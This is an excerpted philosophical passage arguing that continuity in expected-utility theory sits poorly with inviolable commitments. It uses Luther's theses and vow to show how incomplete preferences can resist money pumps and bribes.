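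An agent that maximises expected utility cannot have a commitment that is exempt from trade-offs. This follows from continuity, one of the four axioms in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theorem on expected utility. Suppose Luther prefers keeping his theses and gaining a gulden to keeping them without the gulden, and prefers either to betraying them. Continuity then implies that he would accept some risk of betraying them for the chance of a gulden. If the three outcomes have utilities of 1,000,001, 1,000,000 and 0, he should accept any risk smaller than 1 in 1,000,001.

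The argument from exploitation is also weakest for continuity. Gustafsson claims to have compelling money pumps for the other three axioms, but only something close to a money pump for continuity. If Luther always puts his theses first and considers money only to break ties, he can rank all his options without a cycle, so the dean's trick would not work on him.

It makes more sense to think of Luther's commitment as a limit on what he will do, as Williams thought of moral incapacity, than as an outcome he ranks above every other. If he ranked *not betraying my theses* first, he would have to stay indoors and go hungry whenever that made it even slightly less likely that he would ever recant. People with deep convictions do not live like this. And if his goal were to recant as seldom as possible, he would recant today to prevent himself from recanting twice next year, whereas a man who cannot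 recant would refuse and look for another way to prevent the later recantations.

Preferences with gaps can also describe a person with two such commitments. Suppose Luther puts both the vow and the theses before money, and neither before the other. He prefers one option to another if it is better for one commitment and no worse for the other, and money matters only when two options are equally good for both commitments. If his superior orders him to recant, he cannot rank obeying against refusing, and adding a fortune to either option doesn't change that. These preferences are transitive, and Mia's policy would keep others from exploiting the gap.

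Luther can therefore consistently be torn between two commitments without letting a bribe decide between them. Steinberg's argument from self-prescription needed an extra premise to reach this conclusion. But the preferences give Luther no reason to stop caring about either commitment. He may obey or refuse, and he can keep both commitments either way.
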